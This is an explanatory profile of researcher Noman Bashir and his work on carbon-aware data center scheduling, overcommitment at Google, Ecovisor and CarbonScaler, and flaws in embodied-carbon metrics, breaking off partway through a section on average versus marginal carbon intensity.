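# Noman Bashir: career, research on sustainable computing, and views on the climate costs of generative AI

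## From power engineering in Lahore to MIT and Amazon

Noman Bashir is a computer systems researcher who studies how to cut the energy use and carbon emissions of data centers. He trained as an electrical engineer in Pakistan, earned a doctorate at the University of Massachusetts Amherst in 2022, and began a climate fellowship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2023. He is now an Applied Scientist at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. According to his homepage, he is on the Science, Services, Infrastructure, and Innovation team, where his task is "improving the sustainability of AWS datacenters".

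Before he studied data centers, Bashir worked first on power grids that could not meet demand and then on solar panels.

### Power shortages and solar panels

Bashir earned a BS in electrical engineering at the University of Engineering and Technology in Lahore (2009–2013) and an MS in energy systems engineering at the National University of Sciences and Technology in Islamabad (2013–2016). The earliest paper on his CV is *Delivering Smart Load-shedding for Highly-stressed Grids*, from 2015. In load-shedding, a utility cuts off some customers when demand exceeds supply so that the rest of the grid stays up. Starting in 2015, he mentored undergraduates at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, one of whom worked on making backup batteries last longer.

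His master's thesis, *Using Stressed Grids as a Storage Medium for Renewable Energy* (2016), has a slightly paradoxical title. A grid can serve as a battery in an accounting sense. A house with solar panels exports its surplus at noon, a neighbor uses it, and the house draws the same amount back after dark. A grid that is short of power can use the noon surplus, but it may have no power to return in the evening.

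In 2016 he moved to Amherst for a PhD in computer engineering under David Irwin, a professor of electrical and computer engineering. From July 2017 to June 2020, Irwin and the computer scientist Prashant Shenoy led a National Science Foundation (NSF) project on uncontrolled solar power. In *Software Defined Solar Systems*, Irwin (2018) explained that the grid was not built for large amounts of scattered, intermittent solar generation, so strict caps limit how much may connect. Once an area reaches its cap, no more households can connect solar panels, even when the existing ones are producing very little.

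The project borrowed its solution from computer networks. An internet provider connects new customers even when everyone's maximum speeds add up to more than the cable can carry, and slows everyone down when the cable fills. Solar panels can work the same way because their output is adjustable. A panel's power is its voltage times its current, and it peaks at one particular voltage, which ordinary controllers find and hold. According to CPS-VO's *Software Defined Solar Systems*, a summary of the same project, the same control can hold the panel at a different voltage to produce any desired output below the peak. A panel capable of 300 watts can be set to produce 200. Software can then divide the grid's capacity among all the panels as conditions change, with batteries as buffers. According to the summary, this would allow 3.5 times as many owners to install solar. The drawback is that a panel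 held below its peak wastes energy unless a battery stores it.

Bashir's first papers at Amherst dealt with this problem. A 2017 paper with Irwin, Shenoy and Jay Taneja was about giving solar owners fair shares of grid access. A 2018 paper presented Helios, a solar module whose output a program can set remotely in real time.

His doctoral thesis, *Improving the Programmability of Networked Energy Systems* (2022), belongs to the same line of work. An energy system is programmable, in this sense, when software can read its state, predict what it will do next and change it. In *Designing Systems for Sustainable Computing and AI*, a research statement from his MIT years, Bashir describes his work toward this goal. He combined physical models with machine learning to estimate and forecast solar output, including the effect of snow. He used Bayesian statistics, which update a probability as evidence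 comes in, to spot faulty panels. He also adapted the rate control of computer networks to solar power. These methods rest on the idea that a grid with thousands of small generators, like the internet, needs good measurements, forecasts, and a rule for dividing capacity when there is not enough. The CV lists the intended benefits as reliability, scalability and efficiency.

### The turn to computers

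By 2020 Bashir was also publishing on cloud computing. He worked with Irwin, Shenoy and the doctoral student Pradeep Ambati on a problem facing organizations that own some machines and rent others. They studied how many machines an organization should own, and how long a job should wait for one to become free before the organization pays to rent another. The work concerned schedulers, the software that decides which machine runs each task and when.

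From May to November 2020 he worked at Google on Borg, the scheduler for its data centers, with Nan Deng and Krzysztof Rzadca as mentors. The project let Google put more tasks on each machine by predicting how much of their reserved capacity the tasks would use, and Bashir reports that all of Google's data centers now use the method. As with the solar cap, a cautious rule adds up everyone's maximum, and the total is far above what they use at any one moment. In the summer of 2021 he was a sustainability research intern at the software company VMware, where he developed benchmarks for the environmental performance of its products.

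That August, the NSF and VMware jointly gave $3 million to a project named CarbonFirst (MGHPCC, *UMass Amherst-led Team Awarded $3M Grant to Decarbonize Computing*, 2021). Shenoy led it, with Irwin, Mohammad Hajiesmaili and Ramesh Sitaraman at Amherst and partners at Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). They wanted many small computing sites with their own solar power and batteries instead of a few enormous ones. Software would track its own energy supply and emissions, and move to another site when local renewable power ran short. The team planned to demonstrate these ideas at MGHPCC, a shared computing center in Holyoke, Massachusetts.

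Bashir, still a doctoral student, was not among the investigators named in the announcement. But that year he was first author of *Enabling Sustainable Clouds: The Case for Virtualizing the Energy System*, which argued for the project's central idea. Cloud companies already sell virtual machines, each a slice of a physical computer that behaves like a whole one. *Enabling Sustainable Clouds* proposed doing the same with energy, giving each application its own slice of the solar panels, the battery and the grid connection. Helios, the solar module from his grid research, later became part of Ecovisor, the prototype of that idea.

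After his doctorate, he stayed in Amherst as a postdoctoral researcher with Shenoy until 2023, and his research shifted to carbon efficiency.

### The carbon terms

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, usually measured in grams of CO2-equivalent per kilowatt-hour. Other gases count as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. Carbon intensity varies by place and by hour. Walid Hanafy, one of the Amherst students, says in UMass Amherst's *How One Computer Scientist Is Rethinking Sustainable Computing at Scale* that most grids use a mix of energy sources, and the mix keeps changing.

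Operational carbon is the emissions from the electricity a computer uses while running. Embodied carbon is the emissions from making, transporting and disposing of the hardware and the building that houses it. Carbon efficiency is the computing work done per unit of greenhouse gas emitted. Carbon-aware computing means changing when, where or how fast computing runs to use lower-carbon electricity.

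Suppose a job sorts a million images on 20 servers in five hours, and each server draws 500 watts. The job uses 50 kilowatt-hours. Its operational carbon is 30 kilograms on an evening when the grid's carbon intensity is 600 grams per kilowatt-hour, and 10 kilograms at midday, when plentiful solar power lowers the intensity to 200 grams. Suppose also that making each server emitted 1,200 kilograms and that each lasts 40,000 hours. If those emissions are spread evenly over the server's life, the job's 100 server-hours account for 3 kilograms of embodied carbon at either time of day, which brings the total to 33 kilograms in the evening and 13 at midday.

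| | Evening | Midday |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity used | 50 kWh | 50 kWh |
| Operational carbon | 30 kg | 10 kg |
| Share of embodied carbon | 3 kg | 3 kg |
| Images per kWh (energy efficiency) | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Images per kg emitted (carbon efficiency) | about 30,000 | about 77,000 |

Energy efficiency is the same in both columns, but carbon efficiency is two and a half times higher at midday. A company that measured only its electricity use would see no reason to wait until midday.

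Bashir favors the newer measure partly because, as he argues in his research statement, two decades of energy-efficiency gains made computing more productive without reducing its total energy demand, and such gains are nearing their physical limits. UMass Amherst gives a similar reason for CarbonFirst, saying that few of the traditional savings remain, so growth in cloud computing will lead more directly to growth in energy use.

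### Collaborators

Irwin and Shenoy regularly co-author Bashir's papers. Irwin has worked with him from the solar research through the data center papers, and also co-authored the Google study. Shenoy's group built much of the software, and its students are often the first authors. Hanafy and Qianlin Liang led CarbonScaler, a system that gives a job more machines when electricity is clean, and Hanafy went on to study how much such carbon savings cost cloud customers. Thanathorn Sukprasert examined how far carbon-aware computing can reduce emissions. Hanafy told UMass Amherst that "everyone works with everyone," and most of these papers have five or more authors, so individual credit is hard to assign.

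Hajiesmaili, Adam Wierman of Caltech and the doctoral student Adam Lechowicz supplied the mathematics. One of their papers with Bashir is about a job that can pause and resume, such as one that needs ten hours of computing within the next two days. Each hour, the scheduler has data on the current carbon intensity but not tomorrow's. If it runs the job now, it may miss a cleaner hour. If it waits, the deadline may force it to run the job when the grid is dirtiest, and every pause adds overhead. Algorithms for this kind of problem come with a guarantee that the result will be no worse than a fixed multiple of the best result possible with perfect hindsight. Later papers by the group add forecasts, which improve the typical result, while keeping a guarantee for when the forecast is wrong. The same methods apply to charging electric cars.

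A smaller part of Bashir's work at Amherst dealt with home heating and ridesharing rather than computers. He and John Wamburu studied how to move homes from gas heating to electric heat pumps and how that would affect the local grid. He also worked with Mahsa Sahebdel and Hajiesmaili on matching riders and drivers in ridesharing to cut emissions without treating some of them unfairly.

### The MIT fellowship

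Bashir went to MIT in 2023 as Computing & Climate Impact Fellow at the MIT Climate and Sustainability Consortium (MCSC), which connects MIT researchers with member companies. His adviser there was Elsa Olivetti, a materials scientist. At the same time, he was a postdoctoral associate at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL) under Christina Delimitrou, who works on cloud systems.

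His CV says that in the MCSC half of his role he worked with hyperscalers (the companies that run the largest data centers), utilities and MIT researchers on "tackling the power issues of AI". It does not name the companies. He also worked through the MCSC on the 2024 MIT paper about generative AI that brought him to the attention of the press.

At CSAIL he worked on managing the power that computers draw, and the student projects he supervised at MIT show the range of his work. Gerson Asifiwe studied power oversubscription in clusters that run large language models. This means connecting more servers than the power supply could feed at full load, on the assumption that they will not all peak together, and it applies the logic of the Google project to power. Varun Gohil, with Delimitrou, worked on controlling power for each request in applications made of many small services. Wacuka Ngata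 compared the footprint of large data centers with that of small scattered ones that might run on renewable power, a question left over from CarbonFirst. Anagha Subramanya and Julia Xia, with Olivetti, tried to measure the uncertainty in estimates of embodied carbon.

### Amazon

Bashir moved to AWS sometime between October 2025 and June 2026. MIT interviewed him as a fellow on 17 October 2025, and his CV from that month lists his MIT posts as current. By June 2026, his homepage described the MIT fellowship in the past tense and named AWS as his employer. In August 2026, his profile on the website of MIT's MCSC also gave his title as Applied Scientist.

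The move puts him inside the kind of company he had been trying to persuade. In his research statement, he wrote that nobody had deployed at production scale ideas such as shifting computing work to times and places with clean power. He blamed a lack of incentives and the difficulty of seeing how such measures would affect cost, performance and equipment. He planned to build models of whole data centers to show those effects. It is unclear whether he is doing anything like that at AWS, because his own description of the job is a single line. He also says on his homepage that he cannot currently take media engagements, so it is safest to read his public statements about generative AI as those of an MIT researcher and not as Amazon's.

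### Awards, grants and how well the record is supported

CarbonScaler won the best student paper award at SIGMETRICS 2024, a leading conference on computer performance, and a study of the cost of replacing gas heating won the same prize at a smaller conference on green computing in 2023. The student first authors, Hanafy and Anupama Sitaraman, deserve at least as much credit for those prizes as Bashir. His 2024 CV also lists him as a finalist for several other awards. In the most selective case, his paper with Ambati was one of seven finalists from 380 submissions to the 2020 supercomputing conference. His thesis was nominated for the dissertation award of ACM SIGEnergy, the energy group of the main professional society for computing.

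Nokia granted $57,000 in 2024 for Bashir's project with Olivetti on provisioning and operating sustainable data centers. The NSF gave $325,965 for research on managing heat and electricity together in solar-powered computers. Bashir says this project grew out of one of his papers, but the money went to his adviser and collaborators.

Bashir's own CV is the source for the awards, the sums, the thesis titles, the names of his industry mentors and most of the exact dates. The outline of his career is better supported. MIT's profile lists the same degrees, Amherst postdoc and periods at Google and VMware, although the subjects of such profiles often supply the text themselves. Irwin's CV, hosted by UMass Amherst, independently lists joint papers with Bashir.

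## Software that controls energy use and spare server capacity

Much of Bashir's data center research produced working software. He led the study at Google and co-authored Ecovisor, led by Abel Souza, and CarbonScaler, led by Walid Hanafy.

### Overcommitment at Google

Every task in a Google data center has a limit on how much processor capacity and memory it may use. A conservative scheduler stops adding tasks to a machine once their limits add up to the machine's capacity. Overcommitment means adding more tasks anyway, on the assumption that they will not all need their limits at once.

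A data center can usually promise tasks more capacity than its machines have, because tasks peak at different times. Suppose one task needs 10 cores at noon, another needs 10 at midnight, and each needs 2 the rest of the time. Their separate peaks add up to 20 cores, but together they never use more than 12. In *Take it to the Limit* (2021), Bashir, Deng and colleagues measured this effect in a public record of Google's workloads. At the median, the tasks' separate peaks added up to almost 50 percent more than the actual peak of the machines they ran on. So even if every task's limit exactly matched its peak, there would still be a lot of spare capacity.

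They began with an ideal rule they called the peak oracle, which assumes perfect knowledge of the future. It accepts a new task only if the machine's highest future use, including that task, stays within capacity. No safe rule can fit more work onto the machine. The oracle can't run live, but it can run on old records, where later use is already known, and so serve as a benchmark for rules that use only past data.

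Those practical rules have to be simple, because the calculation runs on every machine alongside the tasks themselves. Bashir and his co-authors compared four:

- The fixed-fraction rule sets the predicted peak at 90 percent of the summed limits. This is a simplified version of the rule Google already used.
- The percentile rule finds the level each task stays under most of the time, such as 80 percent of the time, and adds up those levels.
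- The N-sigma rule takes the average of the machine's total use and adds N standard deviations, a measure of how much that total fluctuates.
- The maximum rule uses the percentile estimate or the N-sigma estimate, whichever is higher.

A hypothetical machine has 100 cores and runs 20 tasks, each limited to 5 cores. The limits add up to 100, so a scheduler that reserves each task's full limit treats the machine as full. But over the past ten hours, the tasks used an average of 50 cores in total, with a standard deviation of 6, and each task used less than 3.2 cores 80 percent of the time.

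| Rule | Predicted peak | Room left | New 5-core tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum of the limits | 100 cores | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed fraction (90%) | 90 cores | 10 | 2 |
| Percentile (80th) | 64 cores | 36 | 7 |
| N-sigma (N = 3) | 68 cores | 32 | 6 |
| Maximum | 68 cores | 32 | 6 |

The maximum rule admits six more tasks. It counts each one at its full limit for the first two hours, until there is enough history to predict its use.

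Bashir and his co-authors call it a violation when the true peak is higher than predicted, as it would be if the original 20 tasks peaked at 75 cores instead of 68. The violation rate is the share of the time that the prediction is too low. A violation does harm only if the scheduler has filled the capacity wrongly predicted to be free and the new tasks run near their limits while the original tasks are at their peak. In this example, the tasks would then need up to 105 cores, and some would have to wait.

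Anyone can calculate the violation rate from old records without risking a live service, but the rate is useful only if it tracks real delays. Bashir and colleagues tested this by following 10,795 Google machines for a month and recording how long tasks that were ready to run waited for a processor. Each additional percentage point in the violation rate was associated with a 14 percent increase in the longest waits (the 99th percentile), relative to machines with no violations. The correlation was 0.95 when they grouped machines with similar rates and averaged each group, but only 0.42 across individual machines. The rate therefore works well for comparing two policies over thousands of machines but poorly for predicting what will happen on one of them. Waits also depend on how busy the machines are. One cluster had fewer violations than another but longer waits because it carried a heavier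 load.

The live trial ran for about a month on 24,000 machines (Bashir's research statement gives 25,000). Half used the maximum rule and half kept Google's existing one. Google had overcommitted its machines since about 2016. Compared with no overcommitment, the existing rule increased usable capacity by more than 10 percent and the maximum rule by more than 16 percent. The headline increase of 10–16 percent covers both rules, so the maximum rule's gain over the existing one was roughly six percentage points.

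The machines using the new rule did about 6 percent more work, but 90th-percentile waiting times fell by 5 percent. A fixed fraction is the same for all machines, whether their tasks use most of their limits or very little. The new rule sends less extra work to machines that are already busy, so the busiest ones became less crowded.

The trial is well documented, and most of the paper's authors worked at Google. Bashir says the system was later rolled out to all of Google's data centers, but the paper covers only the trial. He now presents the project as a way to reduce embodied carbon, because a company that gets more work out of each server needs to buy fewer. That is plausible, but the study measured capacity and did not estimate emissions.

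### Ecovisor

A server's power supply carries no information about whether the power came from a coal plant or a solar panel. Bashir, Guo and colleagues (2021) argued in *Enabling Sustainable Clouds* that this lack of information hinders further carbon cuts. Companies have few energy savings left to make. They can buy carbon offsets, but these become less effective as the remaining emissions shrink, so they cannot bring emissions to zero. The remaining option is for applications to adapt to the supply of clean energy, which requires information about that supply and some control over it.

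The Ecovisor prototype provides both through virtual shares of the grid connection, solar array and battery. The paper *Ecovisor* (Souza, Bashir and colleagues, 2022) leaves open who sets the shares. A cloud company might sell them separately from its servers.

The software balances each application's supply and demand over short intervals, such as a minute:

1. Solar power goes to the application first.
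2. Any surplus charges its battery. If the application has requested faster charging than the surplus allows, the grid makes up the difference.
3. If solar power falls short, the battery discharges, up to a maximum rate that the application sets.
4. The grid covers whatever is still missing, and the application's carbon account records the emissions.

An application can also read the grid's current carbon intensity and cap the power of each of its containers, the packaged units in which it runs. Besides waiting for cleaner power, it can slow down, add containers, or charge its battery from the grid when the grid's power is clean and use the stored power later.

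Souza and his co-authors wanted to show that applications would use these controls better than a single policy for the whole data center. In one experiment based on California's 2020 carbon intensity data, they trained ResNet34, an image-recognition network. The general policy was suspend-and-resume, which stops a job when carbon intensity rises above a threshold and restarts it when the grid is cleaner. This cut emissions by 24.5 percent, but training took 7.4 times as long. The Ecovisor version also paused when carbon intensity was high, but it doubled its processor cores when the grid was cleaner. It cut emissions by a comparable amount (20 percent, according to Bashir's research statement) and delayed training much less.

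In his research statement, Bashir writes that Ecovisor reduced training time "by 2.58×". In the published *Ecovisor* paper (2023), however, training with Ecovisor took 2.58 times as long as it would have without any attention to carbon, compared with 7.4 times as long under suspend-and-resume.

Tripling the cores for model training raised emissions by about 15 percent and finished the job only 12 percent sooner, because processors that train one model together spend time waiting for each other. BLAST, a program that searches for similar genetic sequences, splits into almost independent pieces and did best with three times its usual cores, emitting half as much as under suspend-and-resume and cutting the running time by 83 percent. At four times the cores, the server handing out the work became a bottleneck. A data center operator would not know the right number of cores for each customer's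 program, which is the best argument for giving applications the controls.

Websites need a different approach because they cannot pause. Souza and colleagues ran two copies of Wikipedia under a fixed cap on emissions per second, and then under a budget that allowed the same total over 48 hours. With the fixed cap, pages loaded too slowly when heavy traffic coincided with high-carbon electricity. With the budget, each site saved part of its allowance in quiet hours and used it in busy ones. Both sites met their speed targets throughout, and emissions were about 23 percent lower.

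The group tested all of this on a very small scale. The main prototype was a cluster of tiny computers that drew at most 10 watts each, with a 1.44-kilowatt-hour battery bank and a device that imitated solar panels. For experiments on 16 ordinary servers, the group simulated the power sources because the lab's power supply and the cost of equipment ruled out real ones. The group also counted only operational carbon, treating solar power as free of emissions and leaving out the emissions from making panels and batteries, which matter because the design relies on both.

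### CarbonScaler and the energy cost of saving carbon

CarbonScaler gives a job fewer servers when electricity is dirtier and more when it is cleaner, so the job emits less without finishing later.

Suppose a job needs 8 units of work in four hours. The grid's carbon intensity is 400 grams per kilowatt-hour in the first hour, 100 in the second, and 400 in the third and fourth. Each server draws half a kilowatt. A simple plan runs two servers throughout, and each does one unit of work per hour. A carbon-aware plan runs one server in each high-carbon hour and six in the low-carbon hour. The six servers do only 5 units of work because they lose some time coordinating.

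| | Two servers throughout | One server, six in the clean hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work done | 8 units | 8 units |
| Electricity used | 4 kWh | 4.5 kWh |
| Emissions | 1,300 g | 900 g |
| Average carbon intensity of the electricity | 325 g/kWh | 200 g/kWh |
| Energy efficiency | 2 units per kWh | 1.8 units per kWh |
| Carbon efficiency | 6.2 units per kg | 8.9 units per kg |

The carbon-aware plan emits 31 percent less and uses 12.5 percent more electricity. An extra server emits 50 grams in the clean hour and 200 grams in a dirty one. Adding it in the clean hour therefore lowers emissions as long as it does more than a quarter of the work it would do in a dirty hour. Below that, coordination adds more emissions than the clean electricity saves.

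To make this choice, CarbonScaler needs data on how well a job speeds up with more servers and how clean the grid will be. Hanafy, Liang and colleagues (2023) built it on Kubernetes, a common system for managing containers, and added a simulator that estimates the savings before a job runs. They tested it on a commercial cloud with machine learning and other parallel computing jobs. It could cut emissions by 51 percent compared with ignoring carbon, by 37 percent compared with suspend-and-resume, and by 8 percent compared with the best static scaling policy, which does not keep adjusting the number of servers. The last figure suggests that most of the benefit comes from scaling up in clean hours and that continually adjusting the number of servers adds a modest amount, although someone would still have to find the best static setting for each job.

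Hanafy, Bostandoost and colleagues (2023), in *The War of the Efficiencies*, describe the general trade-off between carbon and energy efficiency. Carbon efficiency equals energy efficiency divided by carbon intensity. When grids ran on coal and oil, which have similar carbon intensities, grid carbon intensity hardly changed, so saving energy saved carbon in the same proportion. Solar and wind power make carbon intensity rise and fall, so using cleaner electricity can now raise carbon efficiency even if energy efficiency gets worse. In the table, energy efficiency falls by 11 percent, but carbon intensity falls by 38 percent.

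Almost every way of shifting computing to cleaner electricity uses some extra energy. A job that pauses has to save and reload its state, one that moves to another city has to copy its data across the network, and a processor that speeds up draws disproportionately more power. Using three years of carbon data from Ontario, the study simulated jobs that ran on more servers when electricity was cleaner and still finished on time. When each additional server reduced the output per server by 5 percent, carbon efficiency rose by 68 percent and energy efficiency fell by 15 percent. When the reduction was 15 percent, carbon efficiency rose by only 34 percent and energy efficiency fell by more than 25 percent.

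These simulations assumed perfect knowledge of future carbon intensity and used mathematical models of jobs instead of real programs, so a real scheduler would probably do somewhat worse. The trade also costs money, and Hanafy and colleagues admit that wasting energy on purpose makes no business sense, especially while carbon emissions carry no penalty. It is even harder to justify where electricity is scarce, and a newer research page from the same university, *Energy Efficient and Grid-Interactive Datacenters*, describes energy as now the biggest constraint on AI and cloud data centers. The conflict between saving energy and cutting carbon would disappear on a fully clean grid, where only energy would be left to save.

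### Use in production data centers

This software does little for the climate unless companies adopt it. Bashir remarked that "spatiotemporal workload migrations" had no production-scale deployment. If he meant all carbon-aware scheduling, that is too strong, because Google was already delaying work across its data centers in 2021 until hours when electricity was cleaner.

*Carbon-Aware Computing for Datacenters* (Radovanović, Koningstein and colleagues, 2021) describes how Google shifts computing work to hours when the grid is cleaner. Every day, the company forecasts the next day's carbon intensity and the demand on each cluster of machines, then sets an hourly ceiling on each cluster's capacity. The ceiling is usually lower when the grid is dirty and higher when it is clean. Borg, Google's cluster manager, treats the ceiling as the cluster's real size, so work that does not fit waits in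 a queue. The system delays only work that can wait up to a day, such as video processing and some machine learning. It does not delay Search, Maps or the virtual machines that cloud customers rent. If a cluster's demand comes close to its daily ceiling two days in a row, the system can stop limiting that cluster for a week.

Google tested the system by randomly switching it on or off for each cluster each day, starting in February 2021. With the system on, average power use fell by 1–2 percent in the hours when electricity was most carbon-intensive. The effect was small because much of the load could not be moved. In one cluster, halving the flexible work lowered total power by only about 8 percent. These results cannot be compared directly with CarbonScaler's 51 percent because they measure power rather than carbon. Radovanović and colleagues gave no figure for the carbon saved, arguing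 that calculating it from power and carbon intensity does not necessarily give the right answer.

Bashir may have been referring more narrowly to moving work between places as well as times. In 2021, Google still described shifting work between locations as a future improvement, and its paper does not show whether it had begun doing so by the time he wrote. He presumably knew that Google shifted work between times, since *The War of the Efficiencies*, which he co-wrote, cites Google's work on it.

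Incentives probably explain much of the gap between research and practice. Overcommitment lets Google buy fewer servers without users noticing, while carbon-aware scheduling usually raises the electricity bill or delays the work. Google's time shifting is a partial exception, because it also lowers the peaks in power use, which saves money on new data centers. In 2022, Souza and his co-authors wrote of the missing financial incentive, "This is a social problem, not a technical one," and they thought governments would probably have to cap or price carbon.

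Bashir reports that Ecovisor runs on a shared research testbed with NSF funding. According to UMass Amherst, the CarbonFirst team planned a small experimental site in addition to the demonstration in Holyoke, with a 6-kilowatt solar array and 25 kilowatt-hours of batteries.

Hanafy has since led work on Flex (2026), which decides how many servers a whole cluster should have as well as when its jobs should run. According to *Energy Efficient and Grid-Interactive Datacenters*, Flex cut emissions by up to 57 percent and electricity costs by up to 60 percent, compared with ignoring the state of the grid, in tests on Amazon's cloud with records of real workloads. Such savings would give companies a reason to adopt this kind of software even without a carbon price. Wide adoption would cause what Hanafy and his co-authors call the stampede effect, in which many independent schedulers pick the same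 clean hours and regions, compete for the same machines, and lose part of the savings.

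## How carbon measurements can mislead

CarbonScaler and similar schedulers depend on the carbon figures they receive. Since 2023, Bashir and his collaborators have also tested those figures, and some of their results weaken the case for methods his own group developed.

### Sunk carbon

A common way to estimate a job's footprint is to add a share of the server's embodied carbon to the emissions from its electricity. The Green Software Foundation publishes a metric of this kind, Software Carbon Intensity (SCI):

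SCI = (E × I + M) / R

E is the energy the job uses, I is the carbon intensity of the electricity, and R is the unit of work, such as one training run. M is the job's share of embodied carbon, based on how long the job runs and how much of the server it reserves.

Bashir, Gohil and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Sunk Carbon Fallacy* that a scheduler should not use this metric to choose between servers. The emissions from making a server happened before it was switched on, and no scheduling decision can undo them. Counting them repeats the sunk cost fallacy, in which money already spent influences a choice that cannot recover it.

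Take a job that could run on either of two servers a company owns:

| | New server | Old server |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emissions from electricity | 60 g | 80 g |
| Share of embodied carbon | 50 g | 20 g |
| Total according to the metric | 110 g | 100 g |
| Emissions the job actually adds | 60 g | 80 g |

The old server scores better on the metric, but running the job there emits a third more. More generally, if a company owns a fixed set of servers, their total embodied carbon is the same whichever ones it uses, so it minimizes total emissions by using those with the lowest operational carbon.

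Buying servers differs from scheduling work on them because a company can still avoid the embodied carbon of a server it has not ordered. Bashir and his co-authors therefore recommend the combined metric for choosing replacement servers and operational carbon alone for scheduling. A company that used the combined metric for both would tend to buy efficient new machines and leave them idle until they were old.

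In his research statement, Bashir writes that using such metrics to decide where computing jobs run can increase emissions by 24 percent. That figure was calculated for two Intel processors, not measured. Per unit of performance, the older processor emitted 48 percent more from electricity but had a quarter of the embodied carbon, so it scored slightly better on the metric. Total emissions, including the embodied carbon of both processors, were 24 percent higher than if the newer one had done the work.

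The calculation assumed a five-year life and a very clean Swedish grid, with a carbon intensity of 14 grams per kilowatt-hour. It counted the embodied carbon of the processors but not of the rest of the servers. On these numbers, the metric would correctly favor the newer processor at any carbon intensity above about 18 grams, and most grids are far above that. Counting whole servers could raise the threshold considerably, depending on how much the old and new servers differ in embodied carbon. The reasoning holds on any grid, but the 24 percent figure does not apply to an ordinary one.

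Bashir and colleagues also modeled an academic data center at MIT with 740 servers, averaging 9.5 years old. The second most efficient processor type ranked only seventh by the metric. Using that ranking raised the data center's footprint by nearly 30 percent at worst, and by more than 5 percent when 27 to 78 percent of its capacity was in use. They again assumed very clean electricity (10 grams per kilowatt-hour), chosen so that embodied carbon would make up 20 percent of lifetime emissions. They took the jobs from a real record but placed each one only once, as if it would never finish.

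There is still a case for counting embodied carbon in scheduling, because scheduling affects how much hardware a company buys later. A workload of 24 server-hours a day can run on one server around the clock or on six servers during the four hours when electricity is cleanest. If the company has to buy the other five servers, their embodied carbon is not sunk. Some hardware also wears out with use. A solid-state drive wears out after a limited amount of data has been written to it, so a job that writes heavily means the drive must be replaced sooner.

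This objection limits the argument, but the metric is still flawed. It attributes to a job the emissions from hardware the company already has, when the relevant emissions are those from hardware the job will cause it to buy, and the two can be very different. *The case for accurate lifetime accounting in carbon metrics*, a later paper about solid-state drives, likewise calls for better measures of how long devices last and for correct reasoning about their emissions. For example, a company comparing a drive in use with a possible replacement should count only operational carbon for the first, but both operational and embodied carbon for the second.

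### Uncertainty in embodied carbon

Even for purchases, where embodied carbon should be counted, the estimates may be too rough to help. Bashir, Anagha Subramanya, Julia Xia, Olivetti and others extended PAIA, a life cycle assessment tool used by technology companies, to give a range of possible values for a chip's embodied carbon instead of a single number. The range depends on the chip's size, where it was made and the generation of manufacturing technology.

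In one example, Bashir reports only a 1 percent chance of "discernibly" picking the lower-carbon processor, even though its expected embodied carbon was almost 10 percent lower. "Discernibly" presumably means that the difference is large enough to stand out from the uncertainty, but he does not give the threshold. The figure cannot mean that the choice would be wrong 99 percent of the time. If two processors have estimates of 90 and 100 kilograms, each with a standard deviation of 20 kilograms and independent, normally distributed errors, the first has lower carbon about 64 percent of the time.

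Bashir's approach includes only the uncertainty that matters to the decision being made. If both processors come from the same factory, an error in the estimate for that factory's electricity affects both and largely cancels out. Someone designing a chip can likewise ignore the emissions from transporting servers.

The study seems to be unpublished. Bashir's research statement lists it as *Discernible Decision Making under Uncertainty in Sustainable Computing*, dated 2024, with no journal or conference, and Bashir's *Publications* page did not include it in early 2026. Until the method and data are public, the 1 percent figure is best treated as an illustration.

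*CarbonClarity* (2025) later supported the broader point by combining the uncertainty in a factory's energy use, gas emissions, electricity supply and share of usable chips. Average embodied carbon rose from 1.18 kilograms per square centimeter for the older 28-nanometer generation to 2.52 for the 7-nanometer one, and the standard deviation rose from 0.38 to 0.99. A 10 percent difference in embodied carbon between two 7-nanometer chips of the same size would be only about a quarter of a standard deviation.

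### The limits of moving work

Thanathorn Sukprasert led *On the Limitations of Carbon-Aware Temporal and Spatial Workload Shifting* (2023), which appeared at the EuroSys conference in 2024. Earlier studies had usually looked at a few regions or one kind of job. Sukprasert, Bashir and their co-authors used carbon intensity data from 123 regions for 2020–2022 to compare ideal carbon savings with those possible under practical constraints. They found that the practical savings were far smaller, and that simple scheduling rules often achieved most of them.

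Some of the same researchers ran a smaller study, *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals* (Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues, 2024), which simulated one-hour jobs in 65 regions under ideal conditions, with perfect knowledge of carbon intensity. Letting each job wait up to 24 hours cut emissions by 18 percent, while sending it to the cleanest region cut them by about 87 percent. Moving jobs saves more because carbon intensity differs more between grids than it does over a day on a typical grid.

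Limited capacity reduces that larger saving. For example, two data centers of equal size might each be 60 percent busy, on grids that emit 400 and 20 grams per kilowatt-hour. Moving all the work to the cleaner grid would cut emissions by about 90 percent. But the cleaner data center has room for only two-thirds of the other's work, so the actual cut is about 60 percent, and filling it leaves no spare machines there for a failure or a surge in demand. Distance also limits the saving, because a website that has to respond quickly cannot send its users' requests to another continent.

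A scheduler that moves work in time may pick the wrong hours if its forecast is inaccurate, and a job that has to run for 24 hours without a break will use both clean and dirty electricity whenever it starts. Both kinds of shifting also become less valuable as grids get cleaner.

*CarbonEdge* (2025) repeats the conclusion that moving work between places has much more potential, but it relies on earlier research for this, so it does not independently confirm it. It looks for savings over shorter distances, where slow responses would be less of a problem. *Shaved Ice* (2025) notes that public records of cloud workloads do not include how long each job could have waited. Most studies of delayed work therefore rely on simulations or on unusually flexible jobs.

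*Carbon- and Precedence-Aware Scheduling for Data Processing Clusters* (2025), led by Adam Lechowicz and co-written by Bashir, challenges the claim that simple rules are enough. It studies jobs in which some tasks cannot start until others finish. The researchers tested two approaches on a prototype with carbon data from six grids. A simple limit on the whole cluster when electricity was more carbon-intensive cut emissions by 24.7 percent but doubled the average time to finish a job. A scheduler that kept the bottleneck tasks running cut emissions by 32.9 percent, and jobs took 38 percent longer. So a more sophisticated scheduler can be worth having when tasks depend on each other.

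### Average and marginal carbon intensity

All these savings depend on the definition of carbon intensity. Average carbon intensity is the total emissions of the power plants serving a grid divided by the electricity they produce. Marginal carbon intensity is the change in emissions divided by the change in demand, so it reflects only the plants that respond when someone uses a little more electricity.

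The two can give opposite advice. In this invented case, gas plants emit 400 grams per kilowatt-hour and the other sources emit nothing:

| | Grid A | Grid B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current supply | 90% nuclear and hydro, 10% gas | 50% solar, 50% gas |
| Average carbon intensity | 40 g/kWh | 200 g/kWh |
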